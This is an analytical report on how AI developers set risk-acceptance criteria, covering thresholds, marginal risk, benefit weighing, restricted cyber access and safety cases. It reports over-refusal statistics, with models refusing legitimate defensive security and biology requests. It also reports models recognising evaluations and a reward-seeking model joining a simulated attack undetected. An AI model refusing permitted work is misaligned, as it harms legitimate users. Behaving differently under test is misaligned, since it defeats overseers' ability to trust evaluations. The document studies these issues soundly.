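The case for capability thresholds is that a model can't cause severe harm without certain abilities, and developers can test for those abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. If a developer identifies the level at which an ability becomes dangerous and adds strong enough safeguards at that level, the risk should stay acceptable. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this argument, but each step has exceptions.

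Severe harm depends on a model's capabilities in some cases, such as when an amateur needs expert help to make a weapon, but not when the harm comes from incompetence or unfairness. A recruitment tool can wrongly reject thousands of applicants without having any dangerous skill. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged the results of capability tests to be much less uncertain than risk estimates. That claim was stronger then, because it has since become harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that such assessments were more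 subjective than it would like.

Even an accurate test of a model's ability can't tell us how much risk that ability creates, because the risk also depends on who uses the model and what defences they face. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They point out that this can make a threshold too strict. Companies may also unknowingly set thresholds for different abilities at different levels of risk, and so put too much effort into one danger and too little into another.

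The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "strong enough safeguards". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify a level of assurance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that company's new lower thresholds but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully proposes testing risk limits by whether different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. A limit worded as "an acceptable level" is unlikely to pass that test.

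Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits on both risk and capabilities. A company would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then work out which model abilities would push the risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a company will tolerate four extra successful attacks on hospitals by amateurs each year, and expects 200 amateurs a year to try once each. It can then accept a model that raises their success rate by up to 2 percentage points. The company asks experts which test tasks a model would have to complete to raise the rate that much, and uses those tasks as the threshold.

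If 1,000 amateurs try instead of 200, the same threshold allows 20 extra attacks. But anyone who knows how the company set the threshold can see that it depends on the figure of 200, and can ask for a new threshold if that figure turns out to be wrong. Critics can't check a threshold this way if the company didn't base it on a risk limit.

The main objection to risk limits is that risk estimates are too unreliable. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of a scenario, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the result. For now, they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They also consider regulators the most legitimate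 bodies to set the limits, although companies currently set them implicitly each time they release a model.

### The EU's rule and its safety margin

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must explicitly decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk it identifies, it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, which can also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use another criterion. It may go ahead only if it finds both the individual systemic risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or hold it back or withdraw it, then reassess the risks.

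Under the Code, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must explain and justify their choice. METR (2025) turned the Code's safety chapter into a template for developers, with headings for the acceptance decision and for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers.

When a developer compares a risk with its criterion, it must include a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If better prompting has typically added 10 percentage points to such scores, and new tools another 10, the developer should act once a model scores 40%.

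In practice, margins are often less exact. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as a result, the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and kept many research tasks on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

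Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model can reach a dangerous level between two assessments. It can raise an alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable. This avoids needless alarms, but it also lets the company shrink its safety margin just after a model has reached the alert threshold.

Anthropic's experience suggests that margins are hard to calculate. Its first policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The Code doesn't remove this difficulty, but it requires developers to explain how they dealt with it.

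### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

An acceptance criterion can limit either the total risk or only the marginal risk, the part that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, since a developer isn't responsible for all of the risk they pose. They advise stating the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

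The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the payment fraud example, the chatbot added £28 million to a baseline of £20 million a year. If a rival's chatbot had already raised the total to £45 million, the new one would add only £3 million. With a limit of £5 million, the company would reject its chatbot under the first baseline but release it under the second. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers differ in whether they compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

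The current frameworks use some fixed baselines. In its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds, and Google DeepMind assumes a world without generative AI for its misuse thresholds. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, it also considers the models and safeguards already available elsewhere. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if rivals offer similar models with few safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release.

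If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise without any release failing. Suppose each new chatbot is allowed to add up to £5 million a year to the fraud losses that existing chatbots already make possible. If each one adds £4 million, every release passes, and annual losses rise by £4 million each time.

| Release | Fraud losses per year | Added since the previous release | Added since before chatbots |
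|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20m | – | – |
| 1st | £24m | £4m | £4m |
| 2nd | £28m | £4m | £8m |
| 5th | £40m | £4m | £20m |
| 10th | £60m | £4m | £40m |

All ten releases pass, but together they triple the losses. If three companies had taken turns releasing the chatbots, none would have added more than £16 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the whole industry's risk grows undetected.

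European transport regulators also use existing systems as the baseline. Their rule, known as GAMAB from the French for "overall at least as good", requires that a new system bring no more risk than the current state of the art. The first chatbot in the table would already have failed it. When new systems are compared with existing ones, the risk can climb only if the rule tolerates a small increase each time.

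The best argument for using marginal risk is that a developer should judge a release by what it changes. If criminals can get equally good help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. Anthropic adds an argument about competition. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that approach, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. As of July 2026, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

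However, several developers can make the same argument at once. Suppose two companies offer equally capable chatbots, and either one alone would raise annual fraud losses from £20 million to £48 million. Criminals need only one of them, so losses are still £48 million when both are available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own chatbot would change nothing, so by this measure each has a marginal risk of zero, although together they are responsible for £28 million a year. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies count the models they expect rivals to release, because each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

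Anthropic has added some protections against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

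According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. The analysis also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A limit on total risk would deal with the problem more directly. In the example, a ceiling of £50 million would stop the eighth release, because it would bring the losses to £52 million. But a company can apply the ceiling only to its own releases, so a rival could still release the eighth chatbot. A regulator could apply it to everyone. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

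### Combining different risks

A model poses many risks at once, so a developer also has to decide whether to judge them separately or together. American regulators have tried both approaches with rocket launches. They used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million on the combined risk, which is close to the sum of the old ones. A launch with risks of 40, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one, because its total is 60 in a million.

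Separate limits can also be too lenient. Suppose a developer allows a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year for each of 20 severe harms. If the harms are independent and each is exactly at its limit, the chance that at least one occurs in a given year is about 1 in 50. The more finely a developer divides its risks, the lower each limit has to be to keep the total the same.

Under the EU Code, one unacceptable systemic risk is enough to block a release. This prevents a developer from offsetting a high risk of attacks on hospitals against an unusually low risk of election interference. The drawback is that the more assessments there are, the more likely it is that a safe model will be blocked by mistake. If each of 20 assessments had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and the errors were independent, a safe model would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Repeating the failed assessment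 with a stronger test would be a better response than loosening all the limits, provided the developer applied the same scrutiny to results that narrowly passed.

Adding risks together requires a common unit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer could measure the risks from cyberattacks and weapons in expected deaths or economic damage, set the same limit for both, and divide its safety budget consistently. But someone has to decide how much economic damage is equivalent to a death, and whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many regulators avoid part of this problem by setting separate limits for deaths of individuals and for accidents that kill groups. American oil and gas facilities must also meet stricter limits on the risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, however low the average risk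 is.

An AI developer could treat discrimination in a similar way. If it set a limit of 1 percentage point on the gap in wrongful rejections between groups, it could rule out the recruitment tool described earlier, whose gap was 4 points, without putting a price on unfairness. It would still have to justify that limit, but it could do so to the people affected in terms they would recognise.

Setting a separate limit for each risk also doesn't reveal when several safeguards share a weakness. If one jailbreak defeats the filters for weapons, hacking and fraud, all three harms become likely at the same time. The expected harm over many years is still the sum of the three, but the worst year may be much worse than you would expect from three independent estimates. A developer that assesses each risk with a different team could easily miss this, which is a reason to require an overall assessment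 as well. Anthropic's policy requires both an analysis of each threat and an overall assessment, but it has no formula for combining the separate analyses.

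## Weighing benefits against risks

Most acceptance criteria limit a model's risk regardless of its benefits. A fixed limit on fraud losses, for example, would apply equally to a chatbot that helps nurses and one that writes horoscopes. A developer that weighs benefits against risks would tolerate more risk from the nurses' chatbot. Anthropic says it wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly to make sure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms.

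### The argument and its weak points

The argument for weighing benefits against risks depends on four disputable premises: that people can compare benefits with harms, that they know the probabilities well enough, that gains to some people can justify risks to others, and that the developer is fit to judge.

Benefits and harms are hard to compare because they have no common unit. The biased recruitment tool might fill jobs faster, but no price captures the unfairness of its wrongful rejections. The usual reply is that the comparison is unavoidable, since a company that releases the tool has treated faster hiring as worth the extra rejections, even if it never wrote down a price. That doesn't mean the company made the comparison well. A company can also set a limit on some harms instead of weighing them against benefits, and then weigh the remaining harms and benefits only for tools that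 meet the limit.

The probabilities are often little better than guesses. The estimate of extra payment fraud covered a very wide range, and a forecast of how much time a chatbot will save millions of people is at least as uncertain. A rough range can still settle a decision, as it did in that example, if the same option is best across the whole range. It can't if the best option changes within the range, or if the estimate leaves out a disaster that nobody thought of.

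The people put at risk by a decision about deploying a model have usually not agreed to that risk. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie discuss Anthropic's choice of which organisations could use a powerful model to repair their software, and warn that if the company overlooks a flaw in a hospital or power grid, "the cost will be borne by people who never had a say". However, withholding a model also affects people who had no say. When the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, security experts complained in an open letter, reported by Defense One (2026), that the suspension had taken the best models away from defenders. The patients of the hospitals those defenders protect had not been consulted either. Requiring everyone's consent would be impractical, because one person could then block any new road or medicine.

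The consent objection is stronger against how cost-benefit analysis treats losers. Under its standard test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A chatbot that brings its users £100 million and costs fraud victims £40 million passes, even if the victims get nothing. A developer could partly answer the objection by paying into a compensation fund and limiting the risk to any one person, though neither would help someone who had died.

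The developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. It also chooses what to publish. Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic announced its model's successes at finding flaws without saying how often the model raised false alarms. The developer's defenders can argue that it knows the model best and can act sooner than a regulator, which is a good reason to hear its evidence but a weak one for letting it decide alone. Governments can be partial too. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour, and noted that developers of open and closed models each sought rules that would suit them.

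### Three methods on one example

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It can release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted security teams, or withhold it. Criminals might make little use of the model (the mild outcome), use it for ordinary theft (moderate), or use it to shut down hospitals and power stations (severe). The table shows invented net benefits to society in millions of pounds.

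| Option | Mild (probability 0.90) | Moderate (0.09) | Severe (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 100 | 60 | –500 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 45 | –50 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up:

Broad release: 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 60 – 0.01 × 500 = 90.4

Restricted release: 0.90 × 60 + 0.09 × 45 – 0.01 × 50 = 57.55

Withholding the model has an expected value of £0, so broad release is better by about £33 million by this measure. The possible loss of £500 million reduces the total by only £5 million because it is so unlikely. The total also doesn't show that customers would receive most of the gains while hospital patients would suffer most of the severe loss.

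Multi-criteria analysis can include things that have no price. The company scores each option from 0 to 100 on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. One criterion is breadth of access, meaning how widely people share in the benefits.

| Criterion | Broad | Restricted | Withhold | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in ordinary use | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
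| Avoiding severe harm | 0 | 90 | 100 | 30% | 60% |
| Breadth of access | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Total with weights A | 70 | 61 | 30 | | |
| Total with weights B | 40 | 74 | 60 | | |

Broad release scores higher with the first set of weights, and restricted release does with the second. The method shows this disagreement but can't determine which weights are right. Like acceptance criteria, the weights need to be set before the company sees the scores. The scores also leave out how unlikely the severe outcome is, so whoever sets the weights has to allow for that.

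Analysts use robust decision-making when they suspect that their probabilities are wrong. They look for an option that does acceptably well under many assumptions. One way to choose is by regret, the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same scenario.

| Option | Regret if mild | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
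| Broad release | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Restricted release | 40 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Withholding | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Restricted release has the smallest maximum regret. A company that looked only at the worst possible result would withhold the model, since any form of release could lose money. The regret rule also includes the benefits lost by withholding.

The rule ignores probability, so its result would be the same even if the severe outcome had a one-in-a-billion chance. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the company could spend £20 million on preparing hospitals for attacks, which would yield –20, 0 and 60 in the three outcomes. The largest regrets would then be 560 for broad release, 110 for restricted release, 100 for withholding and 120 for the new option. The company would now withhold the model, although the new option has the second-worst score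 and adds no information about the other three.

A more informative test is to vary the chance of the severe outcome while keeping the chances of the other two outcomes in the same ratio.

| Chance of the severe outcome | Expected value of broad release | Expected value of restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.8 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 90.4 | 57.6 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| 10% | 36.7 | 47.8 |
| 20% | –22.9 | 36.9 |

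Broad and restricted release are equally good when the chance of a severe outcome is about 7.7%. Above that, restricted release is better until the chance reaches about 54%, when withholding becomes the best option. At a 1% chance, the severe outcome of a broad release would have to cost nearly £3.8 billion before restricted release became the better choice.

The methods give different answers mainly because they differ in how much they rely on the 1% figure. If the company has good evidence for it, restricting the model is not worthwhile, because it gives up about £37 million of expected benefits in the two better outcomes to avoid an expected loss of £4.5 million. If the figure is a guess and the true figure could easily be 10%, the restriction is worth the lost benefits.

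### Where benefits enter real decisions

Medical regulators have long weighed benefits against risks. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. For a new drug, FDA reviewers set out their reasoning under four headings: the condition, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. They record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions, and they don't have to reduce everything to one score. Existing treatments provide a baseline, so side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a cancer that has no other treatment.

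The FDA can also approve a drug for restricted use. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients registered and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. These conditions protect an unborn child, who can't consent. That makes thalidomide a closer parallel to AI than most drugs, whose risks fall mainly on the patient who hopes to benefit.

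AI developers consider benefits much less formally. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, staff are to outline each frontier model's intended uses and anticipated benefits at the first stage of the process, and compare them with those of similar models. This puts the benefits on record early, but they are forecasts by a company that hopes to use or sell the model, and the FDA would not accept a manufacturer's forecast in place of a trial.

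Governments have had to rely on forecasts too. In 2024 the Lords committee recommended that the British government "rebalance" its strategy towards opportunity. It feared that the country would otherwise miss the benefits of language models, fall behind competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. It wanted more computing power, better skills and support for university spin-outs, but it also wanted faster action on immediate harms. Some of its evidence came from developers, including OpenAI, which assured it that the models would deliver "immense, tangible benefits to society".

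### Restricted access for defenders

Cybersecurity is the clearest case for a compromise between releasing a model and withholding it, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company instead gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders should use the time before then to repair their systems.

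The benefits were real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This count is stronger evidence than a promise but weaker than a controlled trial. Schneier and Lie point out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, so those models might also have found some of the 10,000. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. A fairer test would be to give Mythos to half of a group of similar organisations and a public model to the rest, then compare how many serious flaws each half had repaired after three months.

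The first partners were mostly big technology companies, whose products resemble the code that language models know best, and this left large gaps. Schneier and Lie thought the choice was a sensible start, but worried about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields could use a similar model against software that Anthropic's engineers don't understand. Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists in such fields to have access. Smaller organisations might also have missed the findings. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed its disclosure policy in May under pressure from lawmakers and others, after a congressman wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

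In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number was 200,000, about one in a thousand had access.

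OpenAI took a similar route in August, when *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen other users' requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less often. Anthropic moved to three levels in October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the conditions in detail.

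| Level | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Proof of identity; secure logins; Anthropic retains data, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only; up to 75 users | As above, plus evidence of authorised testing work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | As above, plus a detailed review in collaboration with the US government |
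| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Proof of identity; monitoring; legal attestations; hardware security keys for individual accounts |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing advanced research or simulated attacks | As for Daybreak Blue |

Removing the filters makes little difference when the model itself refuses. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the most permissive model, completed 95.0%. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. A defender who mainly needs clear reports might gain nothing from the riskier model.

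These programmes still exclude people with legitimate work to do. An independent researcher can't get Anthropic's Red Team level, however skilled she is. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest level in two days and for the Red Team level in two weeks, but demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. The conditions exist because one stolen or dishonest account could do a lot of damage, but they favour organisations that already have security departments, which are probably not the ones that need the most help.

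Anthropic and OpenAI both use products to reach defenders who don't have direct access to their models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes changes that let a business customer have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but don't let the customer give the model its own instructions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security firms such as CrowdStrike and IBM use the models on their customers' behalf. A hospital can benefit without anyone vetting its staff, and a criminal who buys the same service gets much less than access to the model itself. However, the hospital has to be able to afford the service, and it can't investigate anything the product wasn't built for.

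Decisions about who gets access have also received less formal scrutiny than decisions about capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after it delayed Astra over a possible Critical rating. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that the two decisions were consistent because OpenAI's framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. If so, the framework omits the decision that a restricted release depends on most.

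### The cost of blocking legitimate work

A broad release with strong filters is another compromise, but the filters block some users' harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none of the requests to analyse logs.

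The models reacted to how a request was worded, refusing 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to raise the refusal rate, which was 21.8% for requests with such a statement and 11.6% for those without. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements, the rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to distrust the claim. A developer that verifies users outside the conversation doesn't have to rely on what they say in it, which is a practical argument for programmes like Daybreak.

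These models are now old, but the problem has persisted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still facing high refusal rates. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an AI agent working alone may simply fail and leave the system exposed.

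Average figures can hide how unevenly safeguards affect users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters passed risky requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The filters could therefore make the model nearly unusable for a biologist's work, even though a novelist might never notice them.

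Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked Fable from answering almost all biology requests, which went to a weaker model instead. Building more precise filters first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and the company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August it introduced a narrower filter, which cut the biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Students and patients could then get answers from Fable about symptoms and test results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

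Suppose, using invented figures, that such a filter blocks 50,000 of a million sessions, and 50 of those are malicious. If each harmless user loses £2 worth of time, the total cost is about £100,000. If each malicious session had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £10 million of damage, the filter prevents an expected £500,000 of harm and is clearly worthwhile. A narrower filter that blocked 85% fewer harmless sessions would save £85,000 of users' time. But if it also missed nine of the 50 malicious sessions, expected harm would rise by £90,000, which is more than the saving. A developer therefore has to measure both how many harmless sessions are blocked and how many malicious ones are missed after every adjustment. Anthropic said it had checked that its new filter would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use biology, but an outsider would need the actual rate to make this calculation.

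The result also depends on who the blocked users are. If one in 100 of them were a drug researcher who lost work worth £1,000, the cost of the original filter would rise to about £600,000, more than the harm it prevented. Weakening the filter for everyone would be a poor remedy, because a small group would bear most of that cost. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists, with safeguards that allow more biology work.

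## Who checks the developer's judgement before release

When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, outsiders had to take the company's word that the new filter would still catch dangerous requests. Assurance is the evidence and checking that give other people grounds to trust such a claim. For a language model, it can come from internal reviewers, a written safety case, outside evaluators or government testers. The reviewers, evaluators and testers see very different information, and few of them can stop a release.

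| Source of assurance | What it covers | Access | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Test results and safeguards | Potentially everything the company has | The company's leaders or board |
| Safety case | The whole argument that a release is safe enough | Whatever evidence the developer puts in | Whoever must approve the case, usually the company's own leaders |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly dangerous abilities | Usually the model alone, through an API | The developer |
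| Government testing | Mostly threats to national security | The model before release, if the developer agrees | In Britain, only the developer; American and EU officials have some powers to restrict a model |

Several checks are much better than one only if they don't share a blind spot. Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous fault in five. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose all three rely on the developer's test report, and one fault in ten never appears in it. All three miss those faults, which raises the total share missed to about 10.7%. A fourth reviewer with the same report would hardly help, but one who ran new tests might find some of the faults the report left out.

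### Review inside the company

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, asks for more evidence if needed, and recommends whether to go ahead. The group can see results that no outsider sees, but the company's leadership appoints its members and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group.

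There is a case for letting company leaders keep the power to overrule a safety panel. Somebody has to answer for the whole decision, including the benefits that the panel doesn't consider, and leaders who faced a veto might appoint more agreeable members. But they are also under pressure to ship. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before a serious breach in July 2026. A compromise would be to allow overrides but require the leaders to explain each one in writing to the board.

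Internal auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures, for example whether the tests in a report took place as described. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the trade-off in staffing this role. Employees can see sensitive systems with less risk of a leak, but outsiders are more independent.

Internal review also depends on staff who feel free to disagree. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety.

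### A safety case in outline

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a release so that others can challenge it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that safety cases for frontier models typically use: the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the ability (control), or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

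The developer of the coding assistant in the risk register example could use all three. The developer's main claim might be that, for the next three months, criminals' use of the assistant will cause expected losses of less than £500,000 a year and have almost no chance of leading to an attack that spreads between hospitals. The outline below uses invented evidence.

- Inability: the assistant cannot run an attack that spreads from one network to another without human help. It failed in all 200 attempts on a simulated hospital network.
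- Control: the filter, the account monitor and the customer checks together stop 19 in 20 criminal attempts. Hired attackers made 1,000 attempts and 50 got through.
- Alignment: the assistant does not break into systems on its own initiative. Reviewers found no such case in 10,000 records of its use by staff.
- Limits: the argument covers one version of the model, on the company's own servers. It lapses if the company adds a tool or publishes the weights, or if someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the filter.

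A critic can now check each claim separately. After 200 failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The 95% confidence level depends on whether the hired attackers were as skilled and patient as real ones.

The alignment claim is the hardest to support, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. The paper also describes Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model at Anthropic that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack, although the company's automated evaluations did not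 detect severe misalignment in it.

An argument that a release is safe can be too weak to rely on even if no single step looks weak. If the release is safe only when all three claims are true, and a reader is 90% sure of each, the reader should be only about 73% sure that it is safe, assuming the claims are independent.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises the more basic objection that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. A long, well-organised document then gives everyone more confidence than the evidence deserves. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had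 flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one, and that the bias is worse when nobody writes the argument down. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them much shorter and calling them "risk cases". A company could meet much of Leveson's objection by paying a second team to write the opposing case and giving both to whoever decides. This defence is weaker if nobody outside the company reads the safety case. An opposing team would also help less with language models than with aircraft, because it can only attack the weaknesses it can find, and engineers know more about how aircraft fail.

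### What outside evaluators usually see

In most outside evaluations so far, the evaluator has tested a version of the model through an API before release. Sometimes the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that the evaluator can measure what the model can do. This kind of access is cheap and fairly secure, and it can reveal an ability that the developer's tests missed. But the evaluator learns almost nothing about how the developer uses the model internally, or whether anyone would notice if something went wrong.

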